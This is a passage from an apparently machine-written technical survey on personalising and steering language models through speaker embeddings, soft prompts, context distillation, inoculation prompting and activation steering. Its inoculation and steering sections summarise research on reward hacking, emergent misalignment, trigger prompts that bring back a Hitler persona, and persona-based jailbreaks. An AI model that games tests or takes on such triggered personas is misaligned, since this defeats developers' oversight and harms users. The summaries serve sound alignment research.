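*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) returns to training each person's vector directly, but uses a pretrained chat model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose weights stay fixed. Each person's vector has 128 numbers, which a small network turns into 24 vectors placed before the prompt, much like a soft prompt. Training adjusts both the 128 numbers and the small network to make that person's posts more probable.

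The small network could cheat by producing the same 24 vectors for everyone. To prevent this, training adds the penalty

max(0, 0.15 − L(other) + L(own))

where L(own) is the model's loss on a post given its author's numbers, and L(other) is the loss given someone else's. If these are 3.00 and 3.05, the penalty is 0.10. It disappears once the author's own numbers do better by at least 0.15.

Meanwhile, an encoder learns to predict each person's embedding from their posts. For a new person, the encoder's prediction is the starting point, and 60 training steps on that person's posts refine it in about 30 seconds.

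To test the method, Cho and Cheong had the model answer questions as people who weren't in the training data. A classifier trained on real posts then predicted each person's Myers-Briggs personality type from the answers. The scores are AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | Questions about everyday situations | Questions designed to reveal personality |
|---|---|---|
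| Refined numbers | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Encoder's first guess | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Written summary of ten posts | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Five posts | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's numbers | 0.499 | 0.468 |

Refinement clearly helped. The comparison with text is less fair, because the encoder could take up to 32 posts as input and refinement could use all of them. The classifier may also respond partly to a person's topics and vocabulary rather than their personality. On two other datasets, which used the Big Five traits, every method scored low and none was consistently best.

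The same study tested whether a speaker's vector can be used with a different model. Cho and Cheong kept the vectors learned with Qwen and trained only a new small network for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama scored 0.592 with the right person's vector and 0.492 with someone else's, a difference of 0.100 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.198). Some information therefore carried over, but much less than Qwen could use.

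The vectors can be partly interpreted. Given people's known personality types, a simple linear classifier could predict the thinking-feeling trait from the 128 numbers with an AUC of 0.741, and the other three traits with AUCs of 0.644 to 0.687. This works only for traits that somebody has already labelled. Without labels for where people live, a woman in London couldn't use it to check whether her vector represents her as living in Leeds.

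### Privacy of stored embeddings

A speaker embedding is useful because it distinguishes one person from another, so it may not be anonymous even without a name attached. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) warns that embeddings of user data can reveal sensitive facts that would be hard to infer from the data itself.

Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, measured how much a chatbot's internal vectors reveal about the speaker. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 chatbot on PERSONA-CHAT and trained a small classifier to guess the speaker's persona from the vector for a single message. The classifier picked the right persona sentence out of 4,332 in 37.6% of cases, compared with 0.7% for always guessing the most common one. Training the chatbot against a simulated attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.5% with almost no effect on the chatbot's replies. Each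 vector in this study encoded one message, and a stored speaker embedding learned from hundreds of messages could well reveal more.

Keeping the model secret may not protect the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings from one model's format into another's without training on matching pairs. This lets someone who steals only the vectors infer facts about the original texts. It's unclear whether this would work on speaker embeddings.

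A fixed vector also acts as an identifier. If a phone sends the same user embedding with every message, the server can link all the messages to one person, even without a name. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, have the phone send a slightly different vector each time:

u = μ + σ × random noise

The phone learns the average μ from the user's texts, keeping the language model frozen, and never uploads μ. A larger σ makes different users' vectors overlap more. The table shows how well GPT-2 predicted the ratings that 1,435 users gave to Kindle books, and how often an attacker who knew every user's μ would attribute a vector to the wrong person.

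| σ | Accuracy | Wrong attributions |
|---|---|---|
| No user vector | 75.1% | – |
| 0 (the same vector every time) | 79.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 79.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.2 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% | 83.3% |

Two thirds of the gain in accuracy remained at the highest setting. But the protection is far from complete, because the attacker would still be right 16.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a random guess among 1,435 people.

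A second version draws the vectors from Beta distributions. Different sets of these distributions can produce the same overall mixture, so a server that receives only the pooled vectors can't recover each user's distribution. With another model, BART, this version raised accuracy from 74.4% to 80.1%, the largest gain in the study. Neither version hides the text itself, which may still identify its writer.

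Cao and colleagues recommend treating stored embeddings like other sensitive data, with encryption, access controls, time limits and a way for users to delete their own. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) notes that if the language model stays frozen, an operator can remove one user's vectors without affecting anyone else's. In the Speaker Model, however, each person's messages also trained the shared weights, so deleting someone's vector removes only part of what the network learned from them.

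## Replacing a written prompt with learned tokens or weights

Someone with access to a model's internals can train a soft prompt instead of writing one in words. Cho and Cheong's 24 vectors per person worked much like this, but the technique comes from two 2021 papers that used it for tasks rather than people.

### Prompt tuning

The simpler version is prompt tuning, which keeps the model's own weights frozen. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) tested it on Google's T5 models in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

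1. Choose a length, such as 20 positions, and create one vector for each. The vectors have the same width as the model's word embeddings and can start as copies of real words, such as the names of the possible answers.
2. Put them in front of the embedded input.
3. Run the model and measure how improbable it finds the correct answer.
4. Trace the error back through the frozen model to the new vectors, and adjust only those.
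5. Repeat for thousands of batches of labelled examples, then store the vectors.

In a model of width 4,096, 20 vectors contain 81,920 numbers, which take up 328 kilobytes at four bytes each. A full copy of the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, takes up 42 gigabytes.

Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors by default and trained a separate set for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Prompt tuning did worse than training all the weights in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. Even a prompt-tuned T5 with under a billion parameters beat the far larger GPT-3 with a written prompt. That comparison favours tuning, because T5 was trained on whole training sets and GPT-3 was given only the examples that fitted in its prompt. Lester and colleagues also chose when to stop training using the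 same questions they report scores on, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

The largest model did well with a single vector, and the vectors' initial values hardly mattered at that size. Most smaller models needed about 20 vectors, and adding more helped little.

Freezing the model may also keep it from learning the quirks of one dataset. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, prompt tuning scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning. But on the five other datasets in that test, the differences were under 2 points and averaged close to zero.

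T5 had been pretrained to fill gaps in text, so Lester and colleagues first trained it for another 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text. According to Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, these adapted models later became the starting point for T0.

### Prefix-tuning

The other method, from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), adds trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, and uses them directly as attention keys and values. With 20 positions in a model of width 4,096 and 32 layers, it trains 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096, or about 5.2 million, numbers, 64 times as many as prompt tuning. Training the vectors directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix with an extra network, which they discarded after training.

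"Prefix-Tuning" tested the method on turning records into sentences, for example from "name: Starbucks, type: coffee shop" to "Starbucks serves coffee". Training a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 worked about as well as full fine-tuning. On summarising news articles, the method did slightly worse, with a ROUGE-L of 35.1 compared with 37.3 for full fine-tuning.

With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning beat fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. In this range, a prefix that started from the activations of real words did much better than one that started from random numbers, even if the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant".

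Li and Liang also tried training only the input vectors, which amounts to prompt tuning. On restaurant descriptions, BLEU fell from 69.7 to 62.2. Their GPT-2 had 345 million parameters, so the drop fits what Lester and colleagues found about small models.

Later work mostly agrees that model size matters for prompt tuning. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, concludes that prompt tuning becomes comparable to full fine-tuning only at around 10 billion parameters, and that the extra positions make the model slower to run. Li and Liang had called this slowdown negligible for prefixes. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) reports that prompt tuning did better with a larger T5 than with the smallest, but so did every other method tested, including full fine-tuning. Putting vectors at every layer seems to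 remove much of the dependence on size. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) matched fine-tuning this way in models from about 300 million to 10 billion parameters.

Li and Liang suggested giving each user a prefix. A server can then answer many users in one batch, because each request has its own prefix and the rest of the computation is the same for everyone.

### Persona tokens in a frozen model

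Kasahara, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Personalized Dialogue System with Prompt-Tuning*, applied prompt tuning to personas by putting 200 trainable "persona info tokens" in front of the conversation and freezing everything else. They initialized the tokens with the embeddings of a PERSONA-CHAT persona, repeated to fill all 200 positions.

They trained one set of tokens for each of the three personas with the most data, each with only 166 to 185 message-reply pairs. They used a tenth of these pairs for testing. To teach the model that not every reply should mention the persona, they added an equal number of short everyday exchanges. Crowdworkers rated replies from 1 to 5. The last column counts replies to persona-related messages that scored at least 4 for fitting the persona.

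| Model and training | Fluency | Engagingness | Relevance | Clearly in persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, all weights | 3.52 | 3.70 | 3.30 | 12 of 50 |
| GPT2-XL, persona tokens | 3.82 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 2 of 50 |
| GPT-J, persona tokens | 3.90 | 3.98 | 3.82 | 19 of 50 |

GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL. Kasahara and colleagues couldn't fully fine-tune GPT-J because their graphics card had too little memory, so they claim that persona tokens get the best results from given hardware. The table supports this. With the same model, though, persona tokens produced far fewer replies that clearly fitted the persona than full fine-tuning did.

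I wouldn't put much weight on that last column.

Raters judged 67 of 150 replies from the small prompt-tuned model to fit the persona even when the messages had nothing to do with it, so the raters may not have used the scale consistently. In Japanese, with about 525 pairs per persona, the order of the two methods was reversed for models of equal size, with 51 of 150 replies for persona tokens and 40 for full fine-tuning.

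Nobody rated a model that had the persona in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that learned tokens work better than a written description. Kasahara and colleagues wanted to avoid text that grows longer with every added fact, but five short sentences take up well under 200 tokens.

### Reading a soft prompt or moving it to another model

Petrov and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can express more than text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a written prompt of 20 tokens carries at most about 300 bits. The 81,920 numbers in a soft prompt of the same length take up 1.3 million bits at 16 bits each. Much of that precision probably makes no difference, but training can place each vector anywhere between the words' embeddings or far from them.

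The same freedom makes a soft prompt hard to read. Lester and colleagues tried to translate soft prompts by finding the words nearest each vector. The words nearest a single vector often formed a sensible cluster, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest words. But the nearest words made little sense when read in sequence.

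Even when a soft prompt's nearest words form readable text, they may misdescribe its task. Khashabi and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts that solved one task while their nearest words spelled out a text the researchers chose, such as the description of a different task. These prompts' accuracy stayed within about 2% of the best soft prompt's. In a more promising approach, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, fed the soft prompt's internal representations back into the model and had it generate a description. The descriptions were more faithful when the soft prompt performed its task well.

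Like a speaker embedding, a soft prompt is tied to the model it was trained with. A model with a different embedding width can't take it as input. Su, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a network to convert soft prompts from one model's format to another's, which worked when the new task resembled those used to train the converter. An operator who changes models every few months would have to retrain or convert a soft prompt each time, but would only have to retest a written description.

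### Gist tokens

Prompt tuning needs a training run for every new prompt. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained a model once to compress any written prompt into a few vectors.

"Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens" added special gist tokens after the instruction and changed the attention mask so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction. During ordinary instruction tuning, the model then had to store what it needed from the instruction in the gist tokens' keys and values to answer well. After training, an operator runs a new prompt through the model once, saves those keys and values, and discards the text. The saved keys and values are much like a learned prefix, but the model computes them in a single pass.

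This method compressed prompts by a factor of up to 26 with little loss of quality, including for prompts that weren't in the training data. It reduced computation by up to 40% but running time by only about 4%. Its main advantage over storing the full prompt's keys and values is that it takes less space. Compression presumably loses exact details first, which would matter more for a persona with an address and a date of birth than for "translate this into French".

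### Context distillation

A developer can also train the prompt's effect into the weights, so that the model needs no prompt at all. This is context distillation. One copy of the model sees the prompt and stays frozen, while a second copy without the prompt learns to make the same predictions. The loss at each token is

Σ P(x | prompt) × log [P(x | prompt) / Q(x)]

where P is the copy with the prompt, Q is the copy in training, and the sum covers every possible next token x. Suppose the prompt says that the speaker lives in London, and P gives "London" a probability of 0.9. If Q gives it 0.02, and all other words count as one alternative, the loss is about 3.2. Once Q reaches 0.8, the loss is about 0.04. The model learns from the full set of probabilities, which contain more information than one sampled reply.

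Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), of Anthropic, introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. To get a pretrained model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, they wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and used most of the context window.

With the prompt, models more often chose the better of two replies in tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they wrote less toxic text. Both benefits grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The prompt made small models, but not large ones, less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones and left the whole context window free. The same team wrote the prompt and many of the test items, so both may reflect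 that team's idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

Distilling a persona description loses the main convenience of text, which is easy editing. If the woman in the description moves to Leeds, the operator has to edit the text and distil it again. The distilled persona may also have a weaker effect on messages unlike those used in training.

### Inoculation prompting

Context distillation trains a model to keep the effect of a prompt after the prompt is removed. Inoculation prompting instead uses a prompt during training so that an unwanted trait will disappear when the prompt is removed. For instance, someone fine-tuning a model on the London woman's messages might want her facts and humour but not her swearing. They would put "You swear a lot" before every training example and leave it out when using the model.

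Two groups developed the idea at the same time and published it under the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

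They also tested a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the general bad behaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the fault had no such effect.

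Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on data that taught a skill along with a fault. In one dataset, every program passed the visible test by cheating, a form of reward hacking. When instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" were added to the training prompts, the model cheated less after training and wrote correct programs more often. The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

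Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. When a model gives the correct token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the correct token is a Spanish word that the model gives a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05.

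To test this, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish when used as an inoculation prompt. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behavior before training were usually better at preventing it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

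Another theory was that the prompt gives permission, so the model doesn't come to see itself as disobedient. Two results count against it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that learned from synthetic documents that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief even in debate, but the belief didn't protect it from emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts did. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter trained to show the fault, then removed the adapter after training. An adapter gives no permission, but it suppressed the fault at least as well as a prompt in many of their tests.

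Part of the effect of inoculation prompting may not depend on what the prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt, including traits the developer wants to keep. Varying the wording sometimes recovered the wanted traits but often weakened the suppression of unwanted ones. The prompt's meaning still seems to matter, since *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger effect from inoculation prompts than from placebo prompts. In its three models, strong inoculation lowered misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

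The method depends on the prompt bringing out the fault, so it works poorly if the model refuses, lacks the ability or doesn't follow instructions. Riché and colleagues found that prompts couldn't stop a model from learning a new cipher or hate speech, while adapters could. Small changes in wording can also matter. In Wichers and colleagues' test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. They also saw signs that longer training weakens the protection.

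Suppressing a fault is not always enough. A model should correct false claims as well as stop agreeing with them, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely correct them.

Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. According to Riché and colleagues, Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up that work at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Average misalignment was highest with their "please hack" prompt, but the rates were low and the error bars wide, so this is weak evidence. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, points out that general prompts worked for Anthropic, while supervised training needs specific ones. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its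 own training examples with the prompt in its context, so the prompt already accounts for them.

The most worrying failure is that the trait can come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify as Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given that sentence again. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the Hitler identity at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the risk varies a lot between prompts.

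In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the original inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own outputs, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's outputs. Replacing the prompt with a learned token doesn't remove the triggers either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), English synonyms of the token, or sentences negating it, often still brought out the bad behaviour.

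A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the finished model with no prompt, the training prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose the test prompts. A prompt brings back more of the trait when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible fix, which is to train the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

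## Steering with directions in the model's activations

Soft prompts, prefixes and distilled weights all require training, but a researcher can find an activation direction without any, by measuring how a model's activations differ between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. Chen and colleagues automated this for personality traits in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Unlike a speaker embedding, which represents a person, a persona vector represents a trait and works in a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

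### From a description to a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, set out the procedure, which begins with a description of the trait in ordinary language.

1. From the description, a language model writes five instructions that ask for the trait, five that ask for its opposite, and 40 questions that might reveal it. Half of the questions are for testing.
2. The target model answers the other 20 questions under each instruction. With ten answers each time, this gives 1,000 answers per side.
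3. A judge model scores the answers. The program drops incoherent ones and any that don't follow their instruction.
4. At a chosen layer, the program averages the tokens' vectors over each answer, and then over all the answers on each side.
5. It subtracts one average from the other.

If h is a token's vector at that layer, the result is

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h with the opposite)

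To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of v at every token:

h ← h + α × v

Suppose the layer has only two numbers per token. If sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and blunt ones average (1, 2), then v is the difference, (2, −1). With a strength α of 1.5, a token at (0, 2) moves to (3, 0.5). A negative α suppresses the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds the vector about halfway through the model, because earlier work found the middle layers most effective.

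The method therefore turns written prompts into a learned vector. The vector is in effect the average change that the prompts make to the activations, so the method fails when the prompts fail. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers. A vector from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model, although some refusals remained in its reasoning.

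A persona vector extracted early in training can still work after much more training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found usable ones after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. To compare strengths across checkpoints, the researchers rescaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation size. Without rescaling, an α of 2 can have a mild effect in one model and a destructive effect in another.

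### Monitoring and training

An operator can also read the activations without changing them. The dot product of v with an answer's average activation measures how far the answer lies in the trait's direction. In the two-number example, this score is −2 before steering and 5.5 after. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used the score and a judge's ratings on models playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

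Chen and colleagues used the same measurement to predict the effects of fine-tuning. They compared the answers in a dataset with the model's own, and the difference along v predicted which datasets would make the model more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, they filtered out the examples that openly showed a trait and used the same difference to find others that still strengthened it.

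To prevent such changes, they added the unwanted vector during training and removed it afterwards. Training then pushes the weights less in that direction, as in inoculation prompting. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training also worked, but made the model less capable.

In a preliminary test for side effects, they fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers, with and without the evil vector. The vector was strong enough to prevent the evil trait when training on a faulty version of the data. Accuracy on MMLU was 72.4% before training, 68.8% after ordinary training and 72.3% after training with the vector. Both trained models made medical mistakes 4% of the time, down from 12% before training.

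*VSPO* (2026) brings steering into reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to make a wanted trait more persistent.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies the averaging method to whole characters. The researchers used a language model to write system prompts for 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers per role from each of three models. They dropped answers that ignored the role and computed a vector for each role from the rest. These vectors differed most along one direction, with roles such as consultant and evaluator at one end and bard and ghost at the other. The models' default character lay almost at the consultant end.

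The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default character minus the average of the role vectors. Role prompts move a model along this axis, and steering can move it further. Qwen 3 32B, given the role of a debugger, normally answered "Qwen" when a user asked its name. After some steering away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

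Distance from the default character only roughly predicts harmful answers. In one experiment, Qwen played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. The correlation between its position on the axis in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon prompts moved Qwen about equally far from its default character, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

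The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Some apparent gradual persona drift may therefore be a response to the latest message.

To keep models near their default character, the researchers set a minimum τ for the position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

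Here v has length 1. If τ is 5, an activation whose component along v is 3 is moved up to 5, and one whose component is 7 stays where it is. Applying this minimum at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the benefit elsewhere may be smaller. The minimum would presumably also make it harder for an operator to have the model play a distinctive character.

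### Vectors compared with prompts

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
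| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge about a person. This fits the poor results for public figures, but it doesn't explain why steering also did badly at making the model write in capital letters. For the woman in London, a vector might make the model more cheerful, but her address would still have to come from text.

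The near-ties on the first two rows make the vectors look better than they are. Across all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. As α grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The gap between the two sides of the training examples didn't predict how well a vector would work (r = −0.045), so an operator has to test each one.

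Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison on three of Chen and colleagues' traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) by setting each vector's strength so that the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The subtracted-average vectors then scored 28.9 to 34.8 for trait expression in three models, while the prompts scored 71.6 to 95.7.

Vectors also make little difference when a model already shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already strong without steering. Of 19 general traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b.

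**AxBench.** Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a broader comparison with 500 concepts. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, even if the answer mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question. The average score was 0.894 for prompting and 0.239 for vectors computed by subtracting one average from another.

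Directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many rarely active features, also did badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that this was partly because the features were poorly chosen and labelled. With a supervised selection method, the features performed nearly as well as LoRA, though LoRA had scored below prompting.

Saving computation and memory is a weak reason to use vectors instead of prompts, because the savings are tiny. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) estimates that in a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt adds about 0.06% to the computation and 2.5% to the memory for stored keys and values. A vector adds almost nothing to either. Better reasons to use a vector are that its strength is adjustable and that users can't override it by typing a contrary instruction. It is also applied at every token, so it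 shouldn't lose influence as the text gets longer and the prompt's share of attention shrinks.

### Learning to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same answer through a model with and without a written prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, as the attention identity implies.

A constant vector can't reproduce that pattern. Suppose a prompt shifts only one token in ten, by 5 units. Adding 0.5 at every token matches the average shift but gives that token only a tenth of the shift the prompt gives it. Adding 5 reproduces that token's shift but also disturbs the other nine, which probably explains much of the lost coherence.

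Their alternative, the Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation:

h ← h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

The direction z, the weights w and the number b are all learned. If w·h + b is 0.9 at one token and −0.4 at another, steering adds 0.9αz at the first and nothing at the second. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the prompt produces. It uses only answers in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle work better than the prompt.

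The table shows trait expression at the prompt's level of coherence, averaged over the same three traits.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

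Varying a vector's strength clearly helps when only one layer has a vector. It matters much less when every layer has one, apparently because later layers can redistribute the effect of constant vectors to the right tokens. So much of the improvement over Chen and colleagues' method comes from training the vectors and using more layers.

PSR did less well on formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt, at most 71.9% with PSR, and 93.1% with both. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, and one direction for "multiple sections" can't distinguish two from three. According to the plain-language summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, PSR handles single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt.

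On the AxBench concepts, PSR in all layers scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. But Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reached a less favourable verdict after measuring more side effects, including changes in knowledge, maths, bias and refusals. They tested 23 methods, and no form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. These are some of their results for the 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2:

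| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Benefit kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Subtracted averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The overall verdict weights eleven side effects equally, so a user who cares mainly about strong expression might still prefer PSR. Both models date from 2024, and their prompts probably work less well than a current model's.

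### Preserving coherence

Standard benchmarks can miss the damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) reports that MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits tested, even at strengths that made the model's text incoherent. Answering multiple-choice questions evidently requires less of a model than writing a coherent paragraph. Anyone tuning α should therefore read the output or have a judge score it.

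They address this by steering fewer components. A token's vector at a given layer combines the output of every earlier layer, so a persona vector extracted there also includes information unrelated to the trait. They compared the output of individual attention heads and found three in one layer that contributed most to all six traits. Disabling the heads that contributed most, starting with these three, sharply reduced the model's ability to follow a persona prompt, but its output stayed coherent.

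Steering only these three heads gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score at acceptable coherence was 60.7, compared with 17.8 for ordinary steering. The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening harmful traits. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to isolate.

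Choosing a different direction can also reduce side effects. *Playing Devil’s Advocate* steers models towards doubtful or critical characters rather than directly away from sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy without any training examples of it and, unlike the direct method, didn't lower accuracy when the user was right.

### Combining several traits

In principle, an operator can add one trait's vector, add half of another and subtract a third. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine vectors this way in *PERSONA* and report a score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. They describe the trait vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning that moving along one hardly changes the position along another.

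Combining vectors doesn't always work so well. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In some pairs of steerable traits, the two traits weakened each other, and both scores fell by more than 20 points out of 100. This never happened when one of the traits was already part of the model's default behaviour. They added both vectors at the maximum strength, though, so some pairs may have failed because the combined change to the activations was too large, and might have worked at lower strengths.

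### Searching for a prompt that matches a direction

The process can also run in reverse, from a vector to a prompt. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, search for short texts that move the activations away from an unwanted trait. If e is the model's activation at the last token, the search maximises

−(e·v)/|e| − λ × (average surprise of the prompt's tokens)

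The first term rewards movement away from the trait. The second penalises tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a larger λ favours more natural text. The program starts with 100 prompts of eight tokens each. In each of 1,000 rounds, it uses gradients to find promising token replacements, tries some of them and keeps the best prompts for different values of λ.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as neutral.

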